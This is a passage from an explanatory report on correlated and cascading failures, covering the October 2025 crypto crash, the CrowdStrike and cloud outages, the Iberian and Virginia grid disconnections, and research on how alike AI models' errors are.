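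In *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026) found that leverage had a moderate effect in their simulation. Reducing their measure of leverage lowered the predicted share of runs that crashed from 17.6% to 13.6%. But because they built the simulated market so that the withdrawal of market makers would be the main source of amplification, the simulation cannot establish how much each factor mattered in reality.

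### Did the market pass the test?

Wright, who works for the trading venue operator LMAX Group, called the crash a stress test that the market, "broadly speaking, passed", in *October's crash shows crypto has come of age*. She compared it with 2022, when failures spread from one cryptocurrency firm to another for months. In October 2025 the liquidations were over in an evening, and buyers returned to pick up cheap assets.

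However, exchanges stayed solvent partly by taking profits from traders who had bet correctly, and Binance offered another $400 million to traders and institutions on top of its compensation for faulty prices. White also warned that losses at trading firms can take months to become known.

The timing protected other markets, because stock exchanges in the United States were shut and Trump had softened his threat by Sunday. Traders had also put up their collateral in advance, so many of the losses fell on them, the insurance funds and traders with profitable positions, leaving smaller losses for outside lenders. In 1987, by contrast, the Federal Reserve had to press banks to keep lending to securities firms. White expects later crashes to spread further as cryptocurrencies become more closely tied to the rest of finance.

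A year after the crash, liquidity had recovered unevenly. CFi.CN's *10/10闪崩一年后 比特币和以太币流动性已重建* (2026) reports that orders within 1% of bitcoin's price were worth about 75% more than on the day of the crash, even though bitcoin was about a third cheaper. Market makers had not returned to the same extent in smaller currencies, where the value of waiting orders was lower than before the crash.

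## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 and the cloud failures of 2025

On 19 July 2024, about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed after the security company CrowdStrike sent them a faulty file. This was a common-cause failure without the feedback loop seen in cryptocurrency's forced liquidations, because no computer's crash made another more likely. In 2025, Google, Amazon and Cloudflare each had a large outage that also began with a single fault in an automated system. In those outages, the computers did interfere with one another, mostly while restarting.

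### Twenty-one inputs, twenty values

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can detect every program start and every file change. This part loads early when the computer starts so that it can catch malicious software that also loads early. Windows closes an ordinary program that makes a serious error, but a serious error by a program in the kernel stops all of Windows.

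Between new versions of Falcon, CrowdStrike sends out content files that describe new methods of attack, and Falcon compares these descriptions with activity on the computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a feature the company added in February 2024 to detect abuse of the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs that a content file could have Falcon check, but Falcon's code supplied only 20.

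Nobody noticed the error for almost five months because the tests, and the first four sets of instructions that CrowdStrike sent to customers, all had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never had to look up the missing value. One of the instructions sent on 19 July required a specific value there instead. The next time Windows reported a message between programs, Falcon tried to read the 21st value in a list of 20, reached memory that it could not validly use, and crashed Windows.

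A separate checking program had approved the file because it relied on the same definition and also expected 21 values. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases for the feature all used the wildcard, so they protected against this fault no better than a single test would have. Falcon's code did not check that a value existed before reading it.

### Why the file went everywhere at once

CrowdStrike released new versions of the program through a staged rollout, in which a small share of machines gets an update first and the rest get it only if those keep working. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), its own staff installed a new version first, then customers who had volunteered to go early, then everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

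None of this applied to content files. CrowdStrike classed them as data, not code, and wanted to deliver them quickly because attackers keep changing their methods. Customers who stayed a version behind still got the file, which could crash any Windows computer running the February version or later. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computers that were offline throughout those 78 minutes were not affected. If the company had sent the file to 1% of the machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have gone an extra hour without the new protection, which is a real drawback when an attack is under way.

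### Repair by hand

Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that already had it. Falcon loads so early that an affected machine usually crashed again before it could download a correction. According to GeekWire, CrowdStrike told its customers to start each computer in safe mode, where Windows loads only what it needs, and delete the file. At 15 minutes a machine, 8.5 million repairs would take more than 2 million hours of work.

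Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers, published repair scripts, and worked with CrowdStrike on a faster way to repair computers in Microsoft's own data centres. By 29 July, the number of Windows computers connected to CrowdStrike was back to about 99% of its level before the update. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so by this measure the recovery took ten days. But the count includes computers that never received the file, so more than 1% of the affected computers may still have been out of service.

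The outage stopped airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies, and its effects lasted into the following week, according to TechTarget. United Airlines was still warning passengers of delays a day after the outage began.

### Less than 1% of Windows computers

The CrowdStrike update affected less than 1% of Windows machines. Microsoft says the disruption was so large because many organisations that run critical services used CrowdStrike.

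Suppose an airline has 10,000 computers. If 1% of the world's computers failed at random, the airline would lose about 100 and rarely more than 130, and check-in staff could move to the next desk. But if the airline has installed Falcon everywhere, a faulty update can crash nearly every Windows computer that is switched on, including the spares. Although the worldwide share of failures could be 1% in both cases, only the second stops the airline, because the correlation among failures of its own machines is close to one instead of close to zero.

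### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and made Falcon check that a value exists before reading it. The company now tests every input with a specific value as well as a wildcard, and it hired two outside firms to review the code.

CrowdStrike also began to release content files in stages. A new file goes to a small test group and then to larger groups, and CrowdStrike waits at each stage to collect data on crashes and false alarms. Customers can choose when and where to accept the files. Staged release is the more important fix because it limits the damage from faults nobody has thought to test for.

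Falcon still runs in the kernel. If it had run outside the kernel, the same mistake would probably have crashed only Falcon, and the computer could have downloaded the fix itself. CrowdStrike says it moves functions out of the kernel as new versions of Windows allow, but that much work remains before a security product could do without kernel access. Moving Falcon out of the kernel depends largely on Microsoft.

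### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google's cloud business rents out computing power and software, and checks each request against rules on who may use what, and how much. On 29 May 2025, Google added code for a new kind of check and released it region by region, as good practice requires. No existing rule used the new code, so the staged rollout could not reveal any faults in it.

Ventrata, a travel software company and Google customer, reposted Google's incident report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a rule with blank fields entered Google's database and was automatically copied around the world within seconds. New code in the checking program could not handle the blanks, so the program crashed in every region, restarted, read the same rule and crashed again.

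Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had built an emergency switch for the new code, and within 40 minutes they had used it everywhere. Smaller regions then recovered quickly. In some larger ones, so many copies of the checking program restarted together that they overloaded the database they all had to read. One region in the central United States took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover, because engineers had to hold back restarts and send some of the load to other databases.

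Suppose 10,000 programs restart at once and each sends a request to a database that can answer 500 a second. If each program gives up after five seconds, 2,500 get an answer and the other 7,500 send their requests again. The database may still be working through the abandoned requests, which delays the new ones. If each program instead waits a random time of up to a minute before its first request, about 170 requests arrive each second, which the database can easily handle.

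Engineers usually combine such random delays with longer waits after each failed attempt, for example one second, then two, then four. Google's checking program lacked this feature. The random delays serve the same purpose as the varied switch-off thresholds on German solar inverters.

The outage also disabled the page where Google reports outages, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice. Some customers ran their own monitoring systems on Google Cloud, so they got no alarm, like FirstEnergy's operators in 2003.

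### Amazon Web Services, 19–20 October 2025

Amazon's outage started in the directory that gives programs the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. Three copies of an updating program maintain this directory from separate locations, so that the loss of one does no harm. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* explains how two of the copies caused the failure between them:

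1. One copy fell far behind while applying a list of addresses.
2. A second copy applied a much newer list and began to delete old ones.
3. The slow copy overwrote the newer list with its old one. It had checked that its list was the latest, but only before it started.
4. The second copy deleted the old list, which was now the one in use.

This left the directory with no address for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia, and none of the three copies could repair it. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, every new connection to DynamoDB there failed. Running several copies protected Amazon if one broke down, but this fault could occur only when at least two were running.

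Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the longer part of the outage followed. Amazon tracks its physical servers through leases, records that a management program has to renew every few minutes. Leases had been expiring while the database was unreachable, and the program now tried to renew so many across the region that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. This is the same feedback loop as a retry storm, and it persisted after the original fault was gone. Amazon had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began to limit incoming work and restart some instances of the management program, which cleared the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

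A backlog of network settings for newly started servers then built up. Automatic health checks tested some of these servers before their settings had arrived, removed them as faulty, and put them back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the checking system and triggered an automatic safeguard that took working equipment out of service. Connection errors ended after engineers turned the safeguard off at 9:36 a.m. Like the relays of August 2003, the health checks reduced capacity when the system was already short of it.

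The outage lasted about 14 and a half hours, until 2:20 p.m., and almost 12 of those hours came after the addresses were back. Servers that were already running kept working, but people lost access to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Disney+ and Venmo, among others, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). Some customers of Redshift, an Amazon data service, could not log in anywhere in the world because the software looked up their user groups in Northern Virginia.

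Amazon turned off the directory automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It is also adding a limit on how much capacity the health checks can remove, which resembles a price band in a stock market.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. One of its filters uses a machine learning model to score how likely a visitor is to be a bot. Every few minutes, Cloudflare sends its whole network a new file listing the features, or traits of a request, that the model uses.

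Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers changed the access permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC. A query that had returned each feature once then began returning duplicates, so the file built from its results grew from about 60 features to more than 200. The software that routes traffic had a limit of 200 features and crashed when the file exceeded it. Customers' websites were returning errors by 11:28.

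Engineers were changing the database gradually, so the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database it reached. The network recovered and failed again as the files alternated. Internal faults don't usually look like this, so the team first suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, happened to fail at the same time, which added to the suspicion. The gradual database change had made the fault harder to recognise because each new file, good or bad, went to the whole network at once.

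Cloudflare was running two versions of its routing software. The bad file made the newer version return errors, while the older one kept working but scored every visitor as a bot. Of the websites on the older version, only those that blocked bots turned people away. At 13:05 engineers reduced the damage by moving two internal services to the older version, so having two versions helped even though neither could read the file correctly.

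Cloudflare sent out a correct file at 14:30. A backlog of logins and retries overwhelmed its customer control panel from 14:40 to 15:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

Cloudflare's first list of repairs included stricter checks on its own files and more ways to switch features off quickly. The list did not include sending out the feature file in stages, because the company considers speed essential against bots. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, according to ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company.

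### How long recovery took after the fix

| Episode | Spread of the fault | Time until the fault was corrected | Time until recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | All vulnerable computers online within 78 minutes | 78 minutes | About 10 days |
| Google Cloud | Worldwide in seconds | 40 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Amazon Web Services | One region, at once | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes |
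| Cloudflare | Whole network, with a new file every five minutes | 3 hours 2 minutes | 5 hours 38 minutes |

In every case, recovery took longer than correcting the fault, but for different reasons. CrowdStrike's customers needed people to visit the affected machines in person, so more computing power would not have helped much. At the cloud companies, the machines could restart on their own, and engineers had to slow the restarts.

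A power failure near London on 20 October 2026 combined a common cause with overload. Google had disconnected one of a data centre's two main power feeds for repairs when the other failed. The generators did not start because the main and standby controllers ran identical logic, and both took voltage on the disconnected feed to mean that the site still had power. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the batteries then ran out, and customers' work moved automatically to two neighbouring groups of data centres. The sudden demand used up their spare capacity and caused errors there too. The main disruption lasted 6 hours 8 minutes, and engineers let traffic back in gradually.

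### Outages at AI providers

Companies that run AI models on their own servers have had similar failures. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed a new monitoring program on all its server clusters within half an hour. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* explains that every machine in a cluster then began sending requests to the cluster's control system, and that each request took more work to handle in a larger cluster. If the work per request is proportional to the cluster's size, a cluster with ten times as many machines has to handle a hundred times the load. OpenAI had tested the program on a cluster too small to show the problem.

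Stored copies of network addresses also kept services working for up to 20 minutes after the control systems failed, so the installation continued. A rollout in ten-minute stages could have missed the fault for the same reason. Engineers identified the cause at 3:16 p.m., just as customers began to notice, but they could remove the program only through the overloaded control systems. The first cluster recovered 80 minutes later. Some of the others stayed slow because many services were downloading what they needed at the same time, and full recovery took until 7:38 p.m.

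In June 2025 a daily operating system update disconnected many of OpenAI's AI servers from the network. As with CrowdStrike, the machines could not receive a simple correction, and engineers had to reinstall the servers' software. About 35% of ChatGPT requests failed at the peak, and OpenAI needed more than 15 hours to restore everything.

After the 2024 outage, OpenAI promised to roll out all infrastructure configuration changes in stages. In June 2026 another configuration change overloaded shared equipment and disrupted ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the service for outside developers for up to two and a quarter hours. OpenAI again listed better staged rollouts among its fixes. Anthropic's chat, coding and developer services also failed together on 29 September 2026, but Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) gives no cause.

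A shared component can also disable models that differ. On 27 February 2026, Google changed the configuration of a safety filter that serves all its Gemini models. The change made the filter fail on certain requests and lose capacity. For nearly two hours, customers got errors from every Gemini model on Google's cloud platform, across three generations. Switching to another Gemini model would not have avoided the problem, because every request passed through the same filter.

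## Mass disconnections in Spain and Virginia from 2024 to 2026

On 28 April 2025, power plants in Spain disconnected in quick succession. The Spanish grid collapsed in about 90 seconds, leaving Spain and Portugal without electricity. Data centres can also disconnect together, because their batteries and generators take over when the grid supply falters. On 22 July 2026, so many data centres in northern Virginia switched to backup power at once that the grid lost about 3,800 MW of demand, though the grid absorbed the disturbance. In both places, disconnections raised the voltage, and the higher voltage made more equipment disconnect.

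### How a disconnection raises the voltage

Alternating current builds up and releases electric and magnetic fields in lines and machines. Engineers call the power that flows back and forth to do this reactive power. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage.

A power line both produces and absorbs reactive power. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that the amount a line produces stays nearly constant, while the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. Suppose a busy line produces 60 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) and absorbs 80, so it takes a net 20 from the grid. If the current halves, the line absorbs only a quarter as much, 20 Mvar, and supplies a net 40 to the grid. Reducing the load on lines therefore tends to raise the voltage, whether a power plant or a customer disconnects.

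Spanish rules made this effect stronger. Wind and solar plants had to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so a plant that stopped generating also stopped absorbing. The resulting rise is roughly

$$\frac{\Delta V}{V}\approx\frac{\Delta Q}{S},$$

where $V$ is the voltage, $\Delta Q$ is the reactive power that the plant no longer absorbs, and $S$ measures how firmly the rest of the grid holds the voltage at that point. If $\Delta Q$ is 100 and $S$ is 5,000, the voltage rises by 2%, for example from 428 to 437 kilovolts (kV). A similar plant nearby that disconnects at 435 kV will go next and push the voltage up again. If that plant can tolerate 440 kV, the loop stops.

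### Half an hour of oscillations

At noon on 28 April, wind and sun supplied about 70% of Spain's electricity, much of it from the southwest. Only ten conventional plants were continuously adjusting their reactive power to steady the voltage, and most were in the centre and north. The number of conventional plants connected was the lowest of the year so far, according to the government inquiry cited in Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*.

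In ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators found that two oscillations, or rhythmic swings in power and voltage, had left the grid more exposed. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 p.m. and mainly affected Spain and Portugal. Bialek attributes it to faulty controls at a solar plant. The second, a slower swing between Iberia and eastern Europe, lasted from 12:19 to 12:22 p.m.

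Operators calmed the oscillations by reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines. Each line then carried less power, which raised the voltage. Because the voltage had been low during the oscillations, operators had also switched off some reactors, which are coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Staff in Spain had to switch reactors by hand. At 12:32 p.m. about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and staff had too little time to connect the rest.

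### The collapse

By 12:32 p.m. the oscillations had subsided and the voltage was below 420 kV, the normal European maximum for such lines. It then began to rise quickly.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants cut output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones by 208 MW; demand from local networks rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
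| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

By 12:33:18 p.m., Spain had lost just over 2.5 GW of generation, about a tenth of its demand. No Portuguese generator had disconnected before then. Eleven seconds later, Spain and Portugal had lost their entire loads of 25,638 MW and 5,900 MW. Most of these times come from POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), and the last comes from Digital Substation.

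Rooftop solar panels contributed to the 317 MW rise in demand. When the panels on a street switch off, the houses draw more from the grid even if nobody turns anything on. Rooftop systems tripped as the voltage on the main lines rose, according to data from two inverter manufacturers. They could trip even when the main lines were within their voltage limits, because the transformers that regulate voltage on local networks adjust only after a delay. Each system was tiny, like those behind Germany's 50.2 Hz problem, and grid operators could not monitor or control most of them.

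Spain had also left little margin for high voltage. It allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some disconnected at lower voltages. At least ten disconnections broke the rules, and the panel found thresholds set too low and relays that tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. However, it could not establish why most of the early trips happened, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026). The evidence that high voltage drove the cascade is therefore strong overall but weaker for its first steps.

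The plants had different thresholds, but this did not help as it had with German solar inverters, because each disconnection pushed the voltage closer to the next plant's threshold. The important similarity was the rule tying reactive power to output, which made many plants raise the voltage when they reduced output or disconnected.

### Why load shedding did not help

Automatic load shedding started as designed in both countries when the loss of so many generators made the frequency fall. Cutting off customers eases such a shortage, but it also reduces the load on the lines and disconnects motors that absorb reactive power. According to Bialek, this raised the voltage further, which disconnected more generators. In Ohio in 2003, the voltage had been too low, so earlier load shedding would have helped.

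The panel's simulations indicate that more equipment able to absorb reactive power within seconds could have prevented the cascade in Spain. More inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids synchronized with the rest of Europe.

Engineers rebuilt the grid by drawing power from France and Morocco and by starting some plants without outside supply. Several attempts to restart regions on their own failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia. Solar plants that nobody could control made it hard to keep small, isolated sections of the grid stable, and telephone systems failed at some generators and local network companies. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 12:22 a.m., about 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at about 4 a.m., after nearly 16 hours. Many areas got power back sooner.

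### The panel and Red Eléctrica

The expert panel found "not a single root cause" and said its report did not assign liability. Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid and had an expert on the panel, had given a more direct account nine months earlier.

Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) blames power plants. It states that the first plants to disconnect did so incorrectly, because the voltage was still within the range they had to tolerate, and that conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Red Eléctrica maintains that its own reactors worked properly, but that such equipment cannot replace the continuous adjustment those plants were required to provide.

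The panel's findings support much of this. Several large conventional plants delivered the required reactive power less than 75% of the time and faced no financial penalty for falling short. But the panel also listed weaknesses that the plants' owners did not control, including hand-operated reactors, Spain's high voltage limit and the fixed proportion for wind and solar plants. The Spanish government's inquiry also blamed both conventional plants and "bad planning" by the grid operator, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*.

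In April 2026, the Spanish regulator CNMC opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica for a possible very serious breach of its duties, and others concerning 19 plants owned by four energy companies (Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout*). The CNMC said the alleged breaches do not by themselves show who caused the blackout (Diari Catalunya's *CNMC Opens Investigation into Red Eléctrica and Energy Giants for 2025 Blackout*).

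The panel's refusal to name one cause makes sense for a feedback loop. Suppose lightly loaded lines contribute 0.3 to $g$, the fixed proportion 0.4 and premature trips another 0.4. The total is 1.1, so the voltage runs away. Removing any one of the three would bring $g$ below 1 and might have saved the grid. Each party can then say, correctly, that there would have been no blackout if somebody else had done better. (These numbers are only an illustration, as nobody has published a breakdown of this kind.)

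Since the blackout, Red Eléctrica has begun authorising wind and solar plants to adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage. The panel recommended this, along with automatic switching of reactors, a 420 kV limit and a requirement that small solar systems stay connected during brief periods of high voltage.

### Three dips in a minute

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230 kV line against lightning failed and short-circuited the line. Relays disconnected the line almost at once, and automatic equipment then tried to reconnect it. Reconnecting normally prevents a long outage because many faults disappear within moments, but this fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another short circuit.

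NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and lowered the voltage in the area to 25–40% of normal. The data centres' own controls, rather than the utility's equipment, disconnected about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid.

Most data centres can handle a single voltage dip. Batteries supply the servers until the voltage recovers, and the site then returns to grid power. But some sites also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch to their backup system until somebody reconnects them by hand. The third dip on 10 July came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. Other sites had a flywheel that supplies power while a diesel engine starts, and these also usually need staff to reconnect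 them to the grid.

The counters are sensible because repeated dips suggest that the supply may be about to fail, and the batteries are meant only for short interruptions. The utility also had good reasons for trying to reconnect. Together, the two schemes turned one broken device into the loss of as much demand as a large city has. If the utility had spaced its attempts so that no minute contained three dips, counters with the typical setting would not have triggered. NERC advises utilities to consider such reactions when they set the timing.

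The frequency rose to only 60.047 Hz and the voltage to 7% above normal. Operators brought the voltage down by disconnecting capacitors, which produce reactive power. A similar event on 17 February 2025 removed about another 1,500 MW in the same area. Texas has also had disconnections since 2023, mostly of cryptocurrency mines, according to slides by the state's grid operator in NERC (2026).

### Two waves on 22 July 2026

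At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a wire came loose on another 230 kV line in northern Virginia. Dominion, the local utility, suspects that badly tightened bolts had made the joint overheat, according to preliminary findings in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). Relays cleared the fault within about a twentieth of a second, as they should, and cleared it again after each failed attempt to reconnect the line.

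Dominion recorded a loss of 2,970 MW of data centre load, followed by another 1,099 MW. PJM, which operates the largest American grid, including Virginia's, attributes the second loss to high voltage caused by the first. If so, every 100 MW that disconnected caused another 37 MW to disconnect, which gives a $g$ of 0.37. If the loop had continued at that rate, the total loss would have reached about 4,700 MW.

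Other equipment brought the voltage back down before that happened. Capacitor banks disconnected automatically, nearby generators absorbed reactive power (266 Mvar in one example), and two reactors were in service within four minutes of the fault. Capacitors and data centres can both disconnect when the voltage is too high, but losing a capacitor lowers the voltage, while losing a data centre raises it further.

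The size of the second wave is uncertain. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM measured a net drop of 3,779 MW and Dominion measured 3,869 MW. Some data centres may have reconnected between the waves, or other customers may have used more power at the higher voltage, but neither company has explained the difference. The times don't match either, because PJM's total load was lowest at 7:56:45, nearly a minute before Dominion logged the second wave at 7:57:40.

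The second wave also came ten seconds after the last failed attempt to reconnect the line. Some of those data centres may have been responding to another dip, as in 2024, rather than to high voltage. PJM's explanation is plausible, but the published times are not enough to confirm it.

| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss of demand | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
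| Return to grid power | Hours for most of the load | Within 30 minutes |

In 2026, people from Washington to Chicago noticed the voltage disturbance, according to McLaughlin of Reuters. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, when the standards allow 30, and reported no significant effect on reliability. The loss was 3.8% of PJM's load but 22% of the load in Dominion's area.

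POWER Magazine describes each transfer as a success for the data centre, because the equipment did what its owner had set it to do. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu agreed that the settings were the cause, but said data centres are too sensitive and should stay connected through a fault that relays clear normally. He compared them with the wind and solar inverters that had once disconnected during minor disturbances.

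The first wave was a common-cause failure, since the same dips reached many sites. The sites' location mattered as much as their similar settings. The two main clusters in northern Virginia can draw up to about 4,250 MW and 2,190 MW, though not necessarily at the same time. If the same data centres had been spread across the country, the dips caused by one loose wire would have reached only a few of them.

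### Rules for staying connected

Data centres were not subject to NERC's reliability standards at the time of the July 2026 disconnection. NERC had issued an alert in May. On 16 July, six days before the disconnection, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for data centres and similar loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The first set is due by 31 December 2026.

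NERC planned for the first set to cover the terms on which data centres connect to the grid and the data engineers need to simulate how data centres behave, including how they trip and recover. It would not specify how deep or long a dip a data centre must ride through. PJM expects NERC to add that requirement in 2027. Better data would still be useful, because grid operators had not anticipated the loss of 1,500 MW in July 2024.

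The draft standards passed their final industry ballot in October. They would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). A hundred 40 MW sites would be exempt, although together they could remove more demand than the grid lost in July 2026. In November, NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

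Texas moved faster on ride-through. Its grid operator proposed voltage and frequency requirements for large electronic loads in November 2025, and the state's utility commission approved ride-through rules in July 2026 (DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). The rules took effect in August. The first facilities built to the new standard were about to open in November, according to Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*. Cooper, who runs a power infrastructure developer, argues that firm rules need not slow construction.

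A NERC working group has also drafted a minimum standard for how data centres should resume drawing power after a fault. Staying on backup power for hours leaves grid operators with a surplus to manage, but if 3,800 MW of demand came back in the same second, the grid would be short of that much power. NERC therefore advises utilities to agree in advance on how quickly large customers may reconnect.

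## How alike today's AI models are

Researchers measure how alike AI models are by giving them the same questions and comparing the answers. They have no list of a model's settings to consult, as grid engineers do when they look up the voltage at which a data centre disconnects. Models from different makers agree more often than they would by chance, even when they are wrong. It is much less certain whether they would also act alike in an emergency.

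### Why firms might share an algorithm that leaves them worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a shock, though people usually worry that a shared algorithm will fail everyone at once when conditions change. The paper models two firms that each hire one person. They choose in a random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

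One of the ways they represent errors is the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking is

$$\frac{\phi^{-d}}{Z}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, $\phi$ measures accuracy, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. If $\phi$ is 2 for each firm's staff and 2.2 for the algorithm, the staff put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. A firm can then expect a hire with this value:

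| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whether or not its rival does. But when both use it, each gets 61.9, less than the 62.1 each would get if both relied on their staff. The algorithm raises the average value of the first hire from 71.4 to 73.9 but lowers that of the second from 52.7 to 50. The second hire is worse because the second firm takes the next name on the same list, whereas a separate ranking would give it a chance to spot a good candidate the first firm missed.

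The loss is small, and it disappears if the algorithm is much better than the staff. With $\phi$ at 3, the algorithm would put the best candidate first 69% of the time and each firm would get 65.4. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in one example, but they also constructed extreme cases in which sharing the algorithm turned a gain into a loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the losses in a similar hiring market and concludes that there is no grave risk to overall welfare.

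### The same wrong answers

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. It uses the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public ranking run by Stanford University. Each question had three wrong options, so models that erred at random would pick the same one a third of the time. The actual pairs did so 60% of the time. In a second set of 349 models, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, pairs picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

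Models tended to agree more when they were more accurate or had shared origins, but the size of each effect differed between the two sets. On HELM, having the same maker added about 2 percentage points, while a rise of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy (a measure of the typical spread between models) added 5.5. On Hugging Face, having the same maker added 6.6 points and having the same basic architecture added 7.6, but a one-standard-deviation rise in accuracy added only 1.4. Models with different brand names could also give nearly identical wrong answers. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

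*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even higher agreement. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right only 70% of the time but made independent errors, their majority would be right about 95% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote cannot identify which one.

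Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that estimates of similarity depend heavily on how often one expects unrelated models to agree. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of questions. Now suppose that half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that on the other half each model independently has a 60% chance of being right. Each model still scores 80%, but both are wrong on 8% of questions.

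When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty in the HELM and Hugging Face data, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no correlation, because the method treated any question that all these models missed as a hard one. Correlation reappeared as they added models from other makers. They could not determine whether the HELM models are independent or so alike that the method cannot detect their similarity.

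In the example, both models fail together twice as often as independent ones would, which makes the second model a worse backup whether the cause lies in the models or in the questions. The cause does affect the choice of remedy, because switching to another maker won't help with questions that are hard for every model.

### How similar are free answers?

Models also give similar answers to open-ended requests, which leave more room for variety than multiple-choice questions. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and scored how close each pair was. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82,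 whereas answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

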